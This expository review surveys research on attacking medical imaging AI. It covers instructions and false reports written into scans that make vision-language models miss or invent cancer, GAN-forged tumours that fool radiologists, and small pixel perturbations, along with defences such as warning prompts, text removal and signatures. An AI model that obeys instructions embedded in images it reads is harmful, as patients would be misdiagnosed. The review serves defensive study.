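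Either kind of text can be visible or hidden. An attacker can hide text by making it tiny or nearly the same shade as its background. In the low-contrast version in the cancer experiment described next, the letters differed from a near-black background by 17 of 255 levels. That is close to the 16/255 limit of the stronger pixel attacks, and a workstation display might reveal this change too. Visible text can also escape notice if it looks like a normal equipment readout.

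### Making models miss cancer

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test in medicine, using four models from 2024. They collected images of 18 patients with confirmed and easily visible cancers: three each of liver CT, MRI, ultrasound, melanoma photographs, endoscopy images and stained tissue slides. They asked the models to describe each image and made 594 attacks, each instructing the model to describe the organ as healthy. The instruction appeared in the typed prompt, in the image itself, or in another image shown to the model first.

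A physician then checked whether each answer reported the cancer. The lesion miss rate is the share of answers that didn't. The paper's attack success rate is roughly the miss rate with the attack minus the miss rate without it. The last column of the table instead estimates the share of initially correct answers that the attack made wrong, assuming that cancers missed before the attack stayed missed.

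| Model | Miss rate, no attack | Miss rate, attack | Reported success rate | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% | 86% |

GPT-4o and Reka Core each lost about 86% of their correct answers under attack. GPT-4o looks considerably more vulnerable by the paper's measure because Reka Core missed so many cancers without any attack that it had fewer correct answers to lose.

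These figures pool all three positions of the text, so they don't isolate the effect of writing inside the image. The instruction did less harm when it appeared in the earlier image. For most of the models, it was about as harmful in the image under examination as in the typed prompt.

Hiding the text by lowering its contrast made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core, but it made the attack somewhat less effective against the Claude models. The miss rate fell from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus. The 14% is lower than Claude 3 Opus's miss rate without an attack, so the model may have failed to read the letters. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues describe the hidden text as not obvious to human observers, but didn't test this on readers.

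The attack worked on every image type, but each type had only three patients, so the differences between types mean little. All 18 patients had cancer, so the experiment couldn't measure false positives.

### Making models invent tumours

Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite error in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*. OCR, or optical character recognition, is the reading of text in images. They asked ten VLMs whether 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour, and analysed 27,000 calls to the models. They inserted a false radiology report into the images instead of an instruction.

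When the report was visible, all ten models classified every healthy scan as showing a tumour, so their specificity was zero. The median attack success rate was 0.97. When the text was hidden so that human reviewers couldn't perceive it, the median attack success rate was 0.57, and median accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.43.

The models performed poorly even without an attack. Their median specificity was 0.59, so a typical model reported tumours in about 41 of every 100 healthy patients. Hidden text raised that to about 84. The effect is large, but some of the false positives under attack would have occurred anyway.

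This attack produced false positives, whereas Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues produced false negatives, so the two papers' success rates shouldn't be ranked against each other. A radiologist could also catch an invented tumour more easily than a false all-clear, because only the invented tumour gives them a specific place to check.

### Surgical video

The direction of the error depends mainly on what the attacker writes. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, using 100 short video clips of operations and colonoscopies. They asked four models questions about the clips, such as whether a needle was still inside the patient or whether there was bleeding. The attack was a line of text in the top right corner that stated the wrong answer and was styled as the status display of detection software.

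The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Model | No attack | First frame only | First half of clip | Whole clip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 71 | 54 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 61 | 29 | 22 |
| o4-mini-high | 65 | 44 | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70 | 39 | 26 | 16 |

Random guessing would score roughly 40% on this mix of questions. Three of the models scored much lower when the text stayed on screen, which would be expected if they often repeated it. A typical clip had about 750 frames, but text in the first frame alone lowered o4-mini-high's score by 21 points.

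The researchers tested false statements about bleeding on ten clips that showed bleeding and ten that did not. A false statement that there was no bleeding reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the bleeding clips from 100% to 77%. A false statement that there was bleeding reduced Qwen's accuracy on the clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues also disguised the text as an equipment readout, such as the gas flow during keyhole surgery. The disguised text and the obvious overlay each reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 93% with the disguised text. They conclude that a surgical team watching the screen isn't a sufficient safeguard. That seems plausible for text disguised as a readout, but they didn't test whether surgeons would notice it.

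### One word on newer models

Better models haven't clearly solved the problem. In April 2026, Güler and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through their ordinary web interfaces on 52 dermoscopy images (magnified pictures of the skin), half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. They placed a single small word on each image, naming the opposite of the true diagnosis. In a second version, they put the word in the file's metadata instead, and in a third they did both.

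Accuracy fell from about 60% to between 0% and 2% for every model and every version. Cleaning the picture would not prevent the effect of the metadata. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same or rose, and the rest of the output, such as the patient's supposed age and the site of the lesion, hardly changed, so nothing else in the answer would have alerted a user.

Accuracy fell to zero in a test where Güler and colleagues chose each word knowing the biopsy result, a design they call a worst case. If a model always repeats the word in the image, its accuracy equals the share of words that are true. If an attacker who didn't know the diagnoses labelled all 52 images harmless, such a model would still score 50% but would miss all 26 melanomas. The models were also weak to begin with, since a coin toss would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas with no attack.

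### Telling the model to be careful

The easiest defence is to add a sentence to the prompt. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues reminded the models to follow the highest ethical standards. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 64.8% to 27.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the reminder didn't significantly help the other three models.

It may have worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the attack was an order to misreport, which a model can refuse. A false label contains no such order. Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues told their models to look only at the tissue and ignore labels and watermarks, which could be misleading. Accuracy on falsely labelled slides rose from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed at zero for GPT-4o. They had also asked the models to flag suspicious cases, but false labels led to significantly more flags in only one of the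 three tasks they checked.

The warning prompts in the brain MRI study did somewhat better. They reduced the hidden-text attack's median success rate from 0.57 to 0.44 and the median false-positive rate from 0.84 to 0.67, but three of the ten models still misclassified every healthy scan as having a tumour. Akbasli and colleagues reasonably judge this protection insufficient.

Asking models to reason step by step had mixed results. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues had them assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. Under attack, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The intermediate assessments were often wrong too, and the researchers infer that the text corrupts the model's perception of the scene. The model may instead take its conclusion from the text and then write observations to match,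 and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers propose a monitor that looks for contradictions between the reasoning and the verdict, but in either case it would miss errors where both are wrong in the same way.

### Asking a second model

In the cancer experiment, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues also gave a second copy of each model the first copy's answer, and told it to search the image for malicious content and correct the answer if necessary. This didn't help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The second copy received the same image, including the text, so it could make the same error.

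Repeating the question does not reliably expose the error either. The models that Güler and colleagues tested changed their answer between runs on 15% to 25% of images when there was no attack. When the false word was present, they gave the same wrong answer every time in at least 98% of cases. A hospital that treated consistency as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the attacked answers more than the normal ones.

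Another possible check is a different kind of program. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, studied a skin cancer system with two parts. One part retrieves the five most similar photographs from a labelled collection and takes the majority diagnosis. The other is a VLM, which receives the retrieved cases but makes its own decision. The system can raise an alarm if the two disagree.

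With low-contrast text over the lesion, the value of this check depended on an ordinary design choice, whether the software cropped the photograph to the lesion before the search. Shrinking the whole photograph instead made the letters too small for the retrieval part to read, about 2.6 pixels high in one example. With cropping, they stayed about 9 pixels high, and the retrieval part followed the text as well. The question was whether the lesion was cancer, so when both parts were wrong they gave the same answer, and comparing them could not reveal the error. Both were wrong in 55% of cases with cropping and 35% without it. Among cases with at least one error, comparing the answers could catch at most 29% with cropping and 57% without.

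The two designs were almost equally accurate on unaltered photographs, at 77.2% and 76.6%, so once again, testing on them alone wouldn't have shown which design was safer.

Training a model on medical data may not help either. In the skin cancer study by Paul and colleagues, the added text pulled the two biomedical image encoders towards its meaning somewhat more strongly than it pulled the general-purpose encoder CLIP. They compared only three encoders, so this is weak evidence, but it does not support EKFZ for Digital Health's suggestion that models trained specifically on tissue slides would presumably be less prone to these errors.

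### Removing the text first

If a model can't reliably ignore text, the software around it could remove the text before the image reaches the model. The simplest method is to crop the margins. In the skin cancer system, cropping kept text in the margin out of the retrieval step, but it enlarged text on the lesion. Shrinking the image makes small letters unreadable, but it may blur small signs of disease.

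A more selective method is to find the text and cover it. Paul and colleagues ran a text detector on the full-resolution photographs. It caught 83% of the altered images when set to flag 5% of the clean ones. If an attacker altered 10 of every 10,000 images, the detector would catch about 8 of them and flag about 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. An alarm for the presence of text would be useless on ultrasound images, because nearly all of them contain text.

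Tools for removing text from images already exist, because patients' names sometimes appear in the picture and must be hidden for privacy. The one described in *OsiriXGPT* found and covered the labels on 189 of 210 image slices (90%). That would be a weak defence against an attacker, who needs only one missed label and can choose lettering that the tool reads badly. Covering text that lies across a lesion also covers the lesion, so the safe response in that case is to withhold the automated read and retrieve the original image. The software would also have to clean the metadata, because a single word there worked so well as an attack.

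Filtering also removes useful labels. Without the side marker, a model could place a collapsed lung on the wrong side. In the tissue experiments, true labels raised accuracy to 84% or more, but much of that gain came from the model copying a diagnosis that a pathologist had already made. A hospital loses little by hiding such a diagnosis from software meant to give an independent opinion, but it needs to keep the labels that show the side, view and measurements.

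One way to keep the labels is to have a separate program read them, cover them in the picture, and pass on only entries from a short approved list, such as "left" or "right". The program could check each entry against the doctor's order rather than the image file's header, because someone who can alter the file can probably alter its header too. If the program found all the text, a false report would never reach the model, however well an attacker had worded it. Akbasli and colleagues recommend safeguards of this general kind, along with human verification and checks on where an image came from, but the only defence they measured was the warning prompt.

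## Forged and altered scans

Removing text from a scan only helps if the rest of the image is genuine. In a forged scan, the medical content is false because someone has added a tumour, removed one, or generated the whole image with software. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes between a model misreading a real image and the image itself being synthetic.

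Sign-off can catch an error caused by an imperceptible pixel change, because a lung tumour is still visible to a careful radiologist. If the attacker has replaced the tumour with healthy-looking lung, "clear lungs" accurately describes the image, and the radiologist will find nothing to correct. Only an untouched copy of the scan or another examination of the patient can then reveal the tumour.

### How someone forges a tumour

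Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built *CT-GAN*, a program that adds lung cancer to CT scans or removes it. It uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), each a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One network fills in a region cut out of a scan, and the other tries to tell the filled scan from a real one. The researchers trained one GAN on tumours, so it fills the region with a tumour, and another on scans without tumours, so it fills the region with harmless tissue.

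To alter a scan, the software picks a location, cuts out a small cube, blanks its centre and fills the gap to fit the surrounding anatomy. It then adds grain to match the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back. Training each program took 26 hours on one graphics card, and each alteration takes milliseconds.

A forged tumour had to match its surroundings to pass as real. When the researchers automatically pasted in real tumours from other patients' scans, a radiologist recognised all ten forgeries, because the pasted tumours cut across airways and their grain didn't match the rest of the scan. The same radiologist called three of ten real scans fake.

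Image editors that follow typed instructions can now convincingly add lesions to real scans or remove them, according to *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026). Forgers therefore no longer need to train their own network. The paper's collection of such edits covers 19 diseases.

### Reading a forged scan

Mirsky and colleagues asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to diagnose 80 lung CT scans. The researchers had altered 60 of the scans but didn't tell the radiologists. Software that had won a lung cancer detection competition in 2017 read the same scans. The table compares each read with the patient's true condition.

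| Scans | Correct reads, three radiologists | Correct reads, software |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untouched, no cancer | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Untouched, cancer | 29 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Cancer added | 1 of 90 | 0 of 30 |
| Cancer removed | 9 of 90 | 4 of 30 |

The radiologists read real scans almost perfectly but almost always misdiagnosed patients whose scans had been forged, although they spent about ten minutes on each scan. One radiologist noticed noise around one digitally removed tumour, and nobody reported anything else abnormal about the scans. The few correct diagnoses may overstate how well they did on the forgeries, because in at least one case the noise left by a removal looked like a different kind of cancer. They judged that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

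The software made the same errors as the radiologists, so a radiologist who checked its output against the scan would usually have agreed with it and signed off.

The paper's percentages are inconsistent. Its introduction gives the radiologists' error rate as 99% for added cancers and 94% for removed ones, while its results section gives average success rates of 99.2% and 95.8%. This report uses the counts per patient, which give 99% and 90%. The paper also describes the software as completely fooled, although the software still reported cancer in four patients whose tumours the researchers had removed from the scans. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion, but three radiologists are a small sample, and they read the scans without the history and earlier images that a hospital might have.

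Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested a similar attack on mammograms. Their diagnostic model classified 363 of 438 real images correctly. After a GAN altered those 363, the model misdiagnosed 251 (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer changed the model's diagnosis on 42 of 44 images, and adding them changed it on 209 of 319. The model was fairly weak even before the attack, missing 30 of the 74 real cancers.

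A more accurate model wouldn't solve the problem, because the better a model reads an image, the more reliably it will report what a convincing forgery shows. Adversarial training wouldn't help either, since it teaches a model to ignore tiny changes that have no medical meaning, and a forged tumour has an obvious medical meaning.

### Recognising a forgery

Noticing that an image is fake and diagnosing the patient correctly are separate tasks. A radiologist may suspect that someone has edited part of a lung scan and still not know what the original showed. Most of the newer experiments measure only whether readers notice the forgery.

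After the blind test, Mirsky and colleagues told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, ten of them altered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancers and 87% of those with removed ones, according to the paper's introduction. The results section gives 70% and 90%, which would fit if the researchers counted the software as a fourth reader. The warning may have helped with added tumours but made little difference to removed ones, though there were only five scans of each kind.

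Zhou and colleagues gave five breast radiologists 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and asked whether each was real. They then showed the radiologists 100 real images beside their altered versions and repeated the test with new images.

| Reader's experience | Fakes recognised, before → after | Real images recognised, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
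| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Both columns matter, because a reader who called every image fake would recognise all the forgeries. The examples clearly helped only the reader with 12 years' experience. The reader with 13 years caught more fakes but rejected more real images, so she may just have become more suspicious. Zhou and colleagues didn't ask the readers for a diagnosis, so we don't know how many patients they would have misdiagnosed.

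### Seventeen radiologists and 264 X-rays

The largest of these experiments by number of readers appeared in *Radiology* in March 2026. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them entirely AI-generated. The first set contained 77 real X-rays of various body parts and 77 made by GPT-4o. The second contained 55 real chest X-rays and 55 made by RoentGen, a model built to generate chest X-rays.

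At first the researchers asked the radiologists only to rate the quality of the images in the first set and diagnose them. Seven of the 17 noticed that some were generated. The widely repeated figure of 41% is the share of radiologists who noticed, not the share of fakes they identified. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) adds that the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual, a prompt radiologists don't get in routine work.

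Their diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and generated images, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*. A generated X-ray doesn't come from a patient, so "accurate" presumably means naming the disease the image was made to show, which is what a forger would want.

Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, they distinguished real from fake images in the first set with a mean accuracy of 75% (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%), compared with 50% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from 58% to 92%. Mean accuracy on the second set was 70% (confidence interval 62% to 78%). RSNA's press release describes 62% to 78% as the range across readers, but the paper's abstract gives it as the confidence interval.

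In *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that one in five generated X-rays escaped detection. If that holds for the first set, a mean accuracy of 75% implies that the radiologists also called about three in ten real X-rays fake. Hospital staff would soon learn to ignore so many false alarms.

Years of experience made no measurable difference to how well radiologists spotted the fakes, although specialists in bones and joints did better than their colleagues. Experience gave Zhou's readers no obvious advantage either. Radiologists may spend their careers recognising disease with almost no practice at recognising forgery. Most of the signs that gave the fakes away were features that looked too neat, such as very smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and clean fractures that often broke only one side of the bone.

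Those signs may not last. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether four radiologists could spot chest X-rays made by newer image generators from OpenAI and Google. The radiologists recognised 45.0% of the generated X-rays as fake and mistook 7.6% of the real ones for fakes. They seem to have been less inclined than Tordjman's readers to call an image fake, so the low detection rate doesn't by itself prove that the newer images are more convincing. Averaging their accuracy on fake and real images gives 68.7%, close to the 70% that Tordjman's readers scored on chest X-rays.

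The radiologists caught 56.1% of the fakes when the generators worked from a text description alone, but only 34.0% when the generators added disease to a real, normal X-ray. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could alter their own X-ray in this second way to support an insurance or disability claim.

Fakes made up 80% of the images in that test. If only 10 in every 10,000 images were fake, as in the text-detector example, radiologists who performed equally well would question about 760 real X-rays for every four or five fakes they caught.

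### Software that looks for forgeries

Tordjman and colleagues also gave the sorting task to four general-purpose models. On the first set, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. On the RoentGen images, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5%. None of these older models found every fake in either set, including GPT-4o, which had generated the fakes in the first.

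Specialised detectors do better on images like those they were trained on. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) covers six types of medical image and twelve generators, and its detector outperformed human experts. But *HexMIL* (2026), a study of altered CT scans, reports that detectors still perform poorly on images from generators absent from their training, and a forger can choose such a generator. A detector is usually a neural network too, so an attacker might also add a pixel perturbation designed to make the detector classify the forgery as genuine.

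### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature avoids the question of whether an image looks real. When the scanner creates the image, it computes a hash, a short number that depends on every pixel, and signs the hash with a secret key:

h = Hash(pixels), s = Sign(secret key, h)

The hospital's viewer recomputes the hash and uses the scanner's public key to check that it matches s. If anyone has changed even one pixel, the hash will be different, and a forger can't produce a valid signature for the new hash without the secret key. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes a camera that would sign images in protected hardware at the moment of capture. A signature would expose an imperceptible pixel perturbation just as well as a forged tumour, if the attack came after signing.

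The DICOM format supports digital signatures. Mirsky and colleagues call them the best way to detect tampering, but in 2019 they had not seen any hospital archive use them, even though some vendors offered the feature. A signature helps only if the viewer checks it, and a company that runs a model would have to check the signature on its own copy of the scan.

A valid signature shows which key signed the data and that the data haven't changed since, but it doesn't show that the content is true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. An attacker who controls the scanner's software can forge the image before the scanner signs it. A signature also can't prove who was scanned, so someone who sends a sick friend to the appointment will get a genuine scan of the friend with a valid signature.

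A digital signature reveals changes only to the parts of a file it covers. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticizes C2PA, a standard for recording the origin of photographs and video, for letting some parts of a file change without invalidating the signature. If a hospital signed only the pixels of its scans, an attacker could swap the names on two patients' files without invalidating either signature.

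A missing signature proves very little, because screenshots and re-encoding strip C2PA records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore describes these records as evidence only when they are present. Older scans and phone copies would also arrive unsigned. A hospital that rejects all unsigned images will turn away many honest patients, but if it accepts them without question, a forger can remove the signature. A workable rule might be to accept unsigned images but ask the original provider for a signed copy before any serious treatment.

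### Watermarks and earlier scans

A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in an image's pixels. Some break when anyone edits the image, which can reveal where the tampering happened. Others are meant to survive copying, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests using them to reconnect a screenshot with a fuller signed record. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues found no medical products that used watermarks, and suspected that manufacturers didn't want to add noise to diagnostic images.

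An intact watermark can't prove that the image was genuine when the watermark was added. Companies could also make their image generators mark every picture as synthetic, but a scan without that mark could still be fake, since a forger could use a generator that doesn't add one.

Radiologists can also compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues expect this to expose entirely fake images, and it probably would if, say, an old rib fracture had disappeared. It is much less effective against small edits to a real scan. If last year's scan was clear and the attacker removes a tumour that has grown since, the forged scan will match the old one. An added tumour will look like new disease, which is what radiologists compare scans to find. The earlier scan may also be stored in the archive the attacker has entered, so it could have been altered too.

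Wang and colleagues found that comparison helped. When radiologists saw the edited fakes they had missed, each beside a real X-ray, they picked out 79% of those from the OpenAI model and 84% of those from the Google model. They knew that one X-ray in each pair was fake, so guessing would have scored 50%. The real X-ray also came from a different patient, so the test doesn't show how well comparison with a patient's own earlier scans would work.

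If doubts remain, the hospital can scan the patient again. This takes time and, for X-rays and CT, exposes the patient to more radiation. The new scan will be trustworthy only if the attacker can no longer alter it. In a security test at a working hospital, Mirsky and colleagues showed that a hidden device could intercept images as they left the CT scanner.

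## Whether attacks succeed more often on scans than on everyday photographs

A hidden device that intercepts images as they leave the scanner could add an invisible pixel pattern as easily as a forged tumour. How strong the pattern has to be depends on the model. Since 2019, several papers have claimed that medical models fail at smaller pixel changes than models for everyday photographs do. Laboratory tests show that many medical classifiers fail at tiny pixel changes, but they don't establish that the images are the reason, because the medical and everyday tests also differed in other ways. No study appears to have run the same attack on the same vision-language model (VLM) with both kinds of image, so it is still unknown whether scans are easier to attack when the model drafts reports.

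### A budget of one grey level

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) trained three classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, pneumothorax in chest X-rays, and melanoma in magnified photographs of skin. The retinal and skin images come from cameras, so only the X-rays are scans in the ordinary sense. All three classifiers used ResNet-50, a standard network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and took 224 × 224 pixel images.

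The researchers gave the attacker full access to each network and counted any wrong answer as a success. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at a budget of 1/255.

| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 91.0 | 94.0 | 87.6 |
| One step (fast gradient sign) | 1.2 | 1.9 | 30.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Ma and colleagues write that attacks on everyday photographs often need a budget above 8/255 to succeed in general. They conclude that medical images are much easier to attack.

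They took the photograph figure from a 2017 paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, not from their own experiments. It describes targeted attacks, in which the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. With two labels, there is only one wrong answer to reach. ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, has 1,000 labels, and reaching one chosen wrong label is much harder than reaching any of the 999. The comparison therefore pairs an easy task on medical images with a hard one on photographs.

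Their own X-ray results suggest this matters. They trained two more classifiers, one with "mass" as an added label and one with both "mass" and "nodule". At a budget of 0.3/255, the one-step attack reduced accuracy to 16.3% with two labels, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. Accuracy before the attack was also lower with more labels, falling from 94.0% with two to 84.3% with four, but the share of correct answers lost to the attack still rose from about 83% to 96%. If extra labels make it easier to cause some error, an attacker who accepted any error on ImageNet would probably need a budget far below 8/255.

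The two-label X-ray classifier was also weaker than its 94% accuracy suggests. Its AUC (area under the curve) was only 61%. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing scores 50%. A classifier can have high accuracy and a low AUC if nearly all the X-rays are healthy and it labels nearly all of them healthy. The attack changed this classifier's answers, but the classifier may have been poor at detecting pneumothorax even before the attack.

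Rounding can also erase the changes made at the smallest budgets. A change of 0.3/255 is less than one level in an ordinary image with 256 shades, so it would be lost when the image is saved in that format. A hospital file with 4,096 shades could hold it as a change of about five shades, but it would still disappear if the software reduced the scan to 256 shades before passing it to the model.

### Texture, sharp loss surfaces and oversized networks

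Ma and colleagues suggest two causes, one in the images and one in the networks. Medical images contain fine biological texture, such as the vessels of the retina. The researchers mapped which pixels most affected each classifier's loss, and in some medical images the sensitive area was much larger than in everyday photographs. This gives an attacker more places where a small change has an effect. The researchers call this only a partial explanation, because everyday photographs can also have complex textures.

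The researchers consider the networks a more important cause. ResNet-50 has enough adjustable weights to tell apart 1,000 kinds of object, far more than it should need to separate two diagnoses. The patterns in its middle layers were much simpler for medical images than for photographs. They argue that such an oversized network learns a loss surface that is too sharp.

A loss surface is a graph of how a classifier's loss changes as the image changes. Ma and colleagues plotted it by altering images by up to 8/255 in each of two directions, one computed from the classifier itself and the other from separately trained substitutes. The loss rose steeply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the everyday ones.

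For a small budget, the steepness determines how much an attacker can do:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Here g₁ to gₙ are the gradient's values for the n pixels, and the attacker has changed each pixel in the direction that increases the loss. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, which is a loss of 0.105. The answer changes when the probability falls below 0.5, at a loss of 0.693, so the attacker has to increase the loss by about 0.59. That takes a budget of 1/255 if the gradient's absolute values sum to 150, or about 8/255 if they sum to 19.

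Calling the loss surface sharp is therefore almost the same as calling the network vulnerable, and it doesn't explain why the surface is sharp. The network's size might be the reason, but Ma and colleagues didn't check whether smaller networks trained on the same images had flatter surfaces. They also didn't train ResNet-50 to separate just two kinds of everyday object, which would have shown whether an easy task with few labels makes photographs equally fragile.

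### One attack on cancer scans and small photographs

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) made a stronger comparison in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*. They ran the same attacks on five classifiers that shared one network design, VGG16. Three were built to detect cancer, using 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI. The fourth sorted CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of everyday object, and the fifth sorted 70,000 handwritten digits.

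The figures for the non-medical images come from the preprint, which had not been peer reviewed. The journal version, *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022), appeared the following March. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Images | No attack | PGD, budget 0.002 | PGD, budget 0.004 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CT | 75.4 | 26.9 | 25.6 |
| Mammograms | 76.4 | 27.7 | 23.9 |
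| MRI | 93.6 | 24.3 | 6.4 |
| Everyday photographs | 86.1 | 81.9 | 71.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |

Attacks succeeded with a smaller budget on scans than on everyday photographs or digits. A budget below 0.004 made most answers wrong on CT, mammograms and MRI, whereas it took more than 0.01 on the photographs and more than 0.07 on the digits. The size of the drop in accuracy did not set the scans apart, because the photographs and digits also had large drops. At the most damaging budget tested, accuracy fell by 49.8 points on CT, 52.9 on mammograms and 87.3 on MRI, compared with up to 77.3 on the photographs and 99.1 on the digits.

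Accuracy probably fell less on CT and mammograms because those classifiers had fewer correct answers to lose, not because they were more robust to the attack. The CT classifier was wrong on 24.6% of images before the attack and right on 25.6% under attack at a budget of 0.004. The two figures are 23.6% and 23.9% for mammograms, and both are 6.4% for MRI. These figures would result if the attack reversed almost every answer, because with only two labels a reversed wrong answer becomes right. An attack would reverse wrong answers as well as right ones if it pushed each image away from the model's own answer instead of the true one. If this attack did so, it reversed nearly all the correct answers on every kind of scan.

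The scan classifiers failed earlier than the photograph classifier under the same attack, but the tests weren't equivalent. The scan classifiers chose between two labels and the photograph classifier between ten. Image size may also have mattered, because small pixel changes have less chance to add up in a small image. CIFAR-10 photographs are originally 32 × 32 pixels, and a 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many. Joel and colleagues resized their images, however, so the final sizes may have been closer than the originals.

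The budgets may not match either. Joel and colleagues rescaled the pixels to have the same variance. If the budget applies to the rescaled values, a budget of 0.004 allows a smaller change in brightness on a low-contrast image than on a high-contrast one. In a collection whose brightness has a standard deviation of a quarter of the full range, that budget would allow a change of about a quarter of one grey level.

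Task difficulty could explain part of the gap. When the researchers removed the 20% of scans whose answers were easiest to change, accuracy without any attack rose on the remaining scans by 5.9 points for CT, 3.7 for mammograms and 5.2 for MRI. The images closest to a classifier's decision boundary are therefore the easiest to attack and the most likely to be misclassified without an attack, and a hard diagnosis puts more images there. But the MRI classifier was more accurate than the photograph classifier and still failed much sooner, so difficulty can't explain the whole gap.

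Training also strongly affects how vulnerable a model is. When Joel and colleagues retrained on a mixture of clean and attacked scans, accuracy at the 0.002 budget rose to 67.7% for CT, 63.4% for mammograms and 87.2% for MRI, even though the kinds of scan hadn't changed. In Pramana and colleagues' experiment on VLMs, standard medical fine-tuning made a model much more vulnerable on the same questions. Much of the fragility that people attribute to medical images may come from how developers adapt models to them.

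A review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, uses the CT, mammogram and MRI accuracies at 0.004 as evidence that medical systems are substantially less stable than models trained on everyday images. That claim also depends on the photograph row of the table, so it rests on comparing two-label tasks with a ten-label one.

### What the Luxembourg researchers dispute

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues challenge earlier reports, by Taghanaki and colleagues and by Finlayson and colleagues, that gradient attacks on chest X-ray classifiers succeed 100% of the time. They also object to drawing general conclusions from one image collection and one or two networks. All 16 studies they reviewed had used a single collection of chest X-rays, and nine had tested only two labels. They don't dispute Ma's comparison,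 and because they tested no everyday photographs, their results can't confirm or refute the claim that scans are easier to attack.

One study tested seven models that score each X-ray for 18 findings, using images from three large collections. Two X-rays with the same disease may carry different labels, because patients often have several findings and radiologists disagree. The study therefore measured whether the correct findings stayed among a model's top one or top three answers.

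Under PGD attacks with a budget of 1/255 and 25 steps, the most robust model by the first measure kept the right finding in first place 15.4% of the time. This is an average over attacks computed on several models, so it includes transfer attacks, which are usually weaker. By the second measure, the best average was 35.6%, for a model trained on all three collections. The highest single result was 53.6%, for a model trained and tested on X-rays from the PadChest collection.

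These results refute the claim that attacks always succeed, but they are less reassuring about patient safety. A model that ranks the right disease third has still given a wrong first answer, and three findings chosen at random from 18 would include a given disease one time in six.

The attack may also have been too weak. When the budget increased from 0.5/255 to 4/255, accuracy on the top answer rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. A perfect attacker would never do worse with a larger budget, because it could still make every change the smaller budget allows. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

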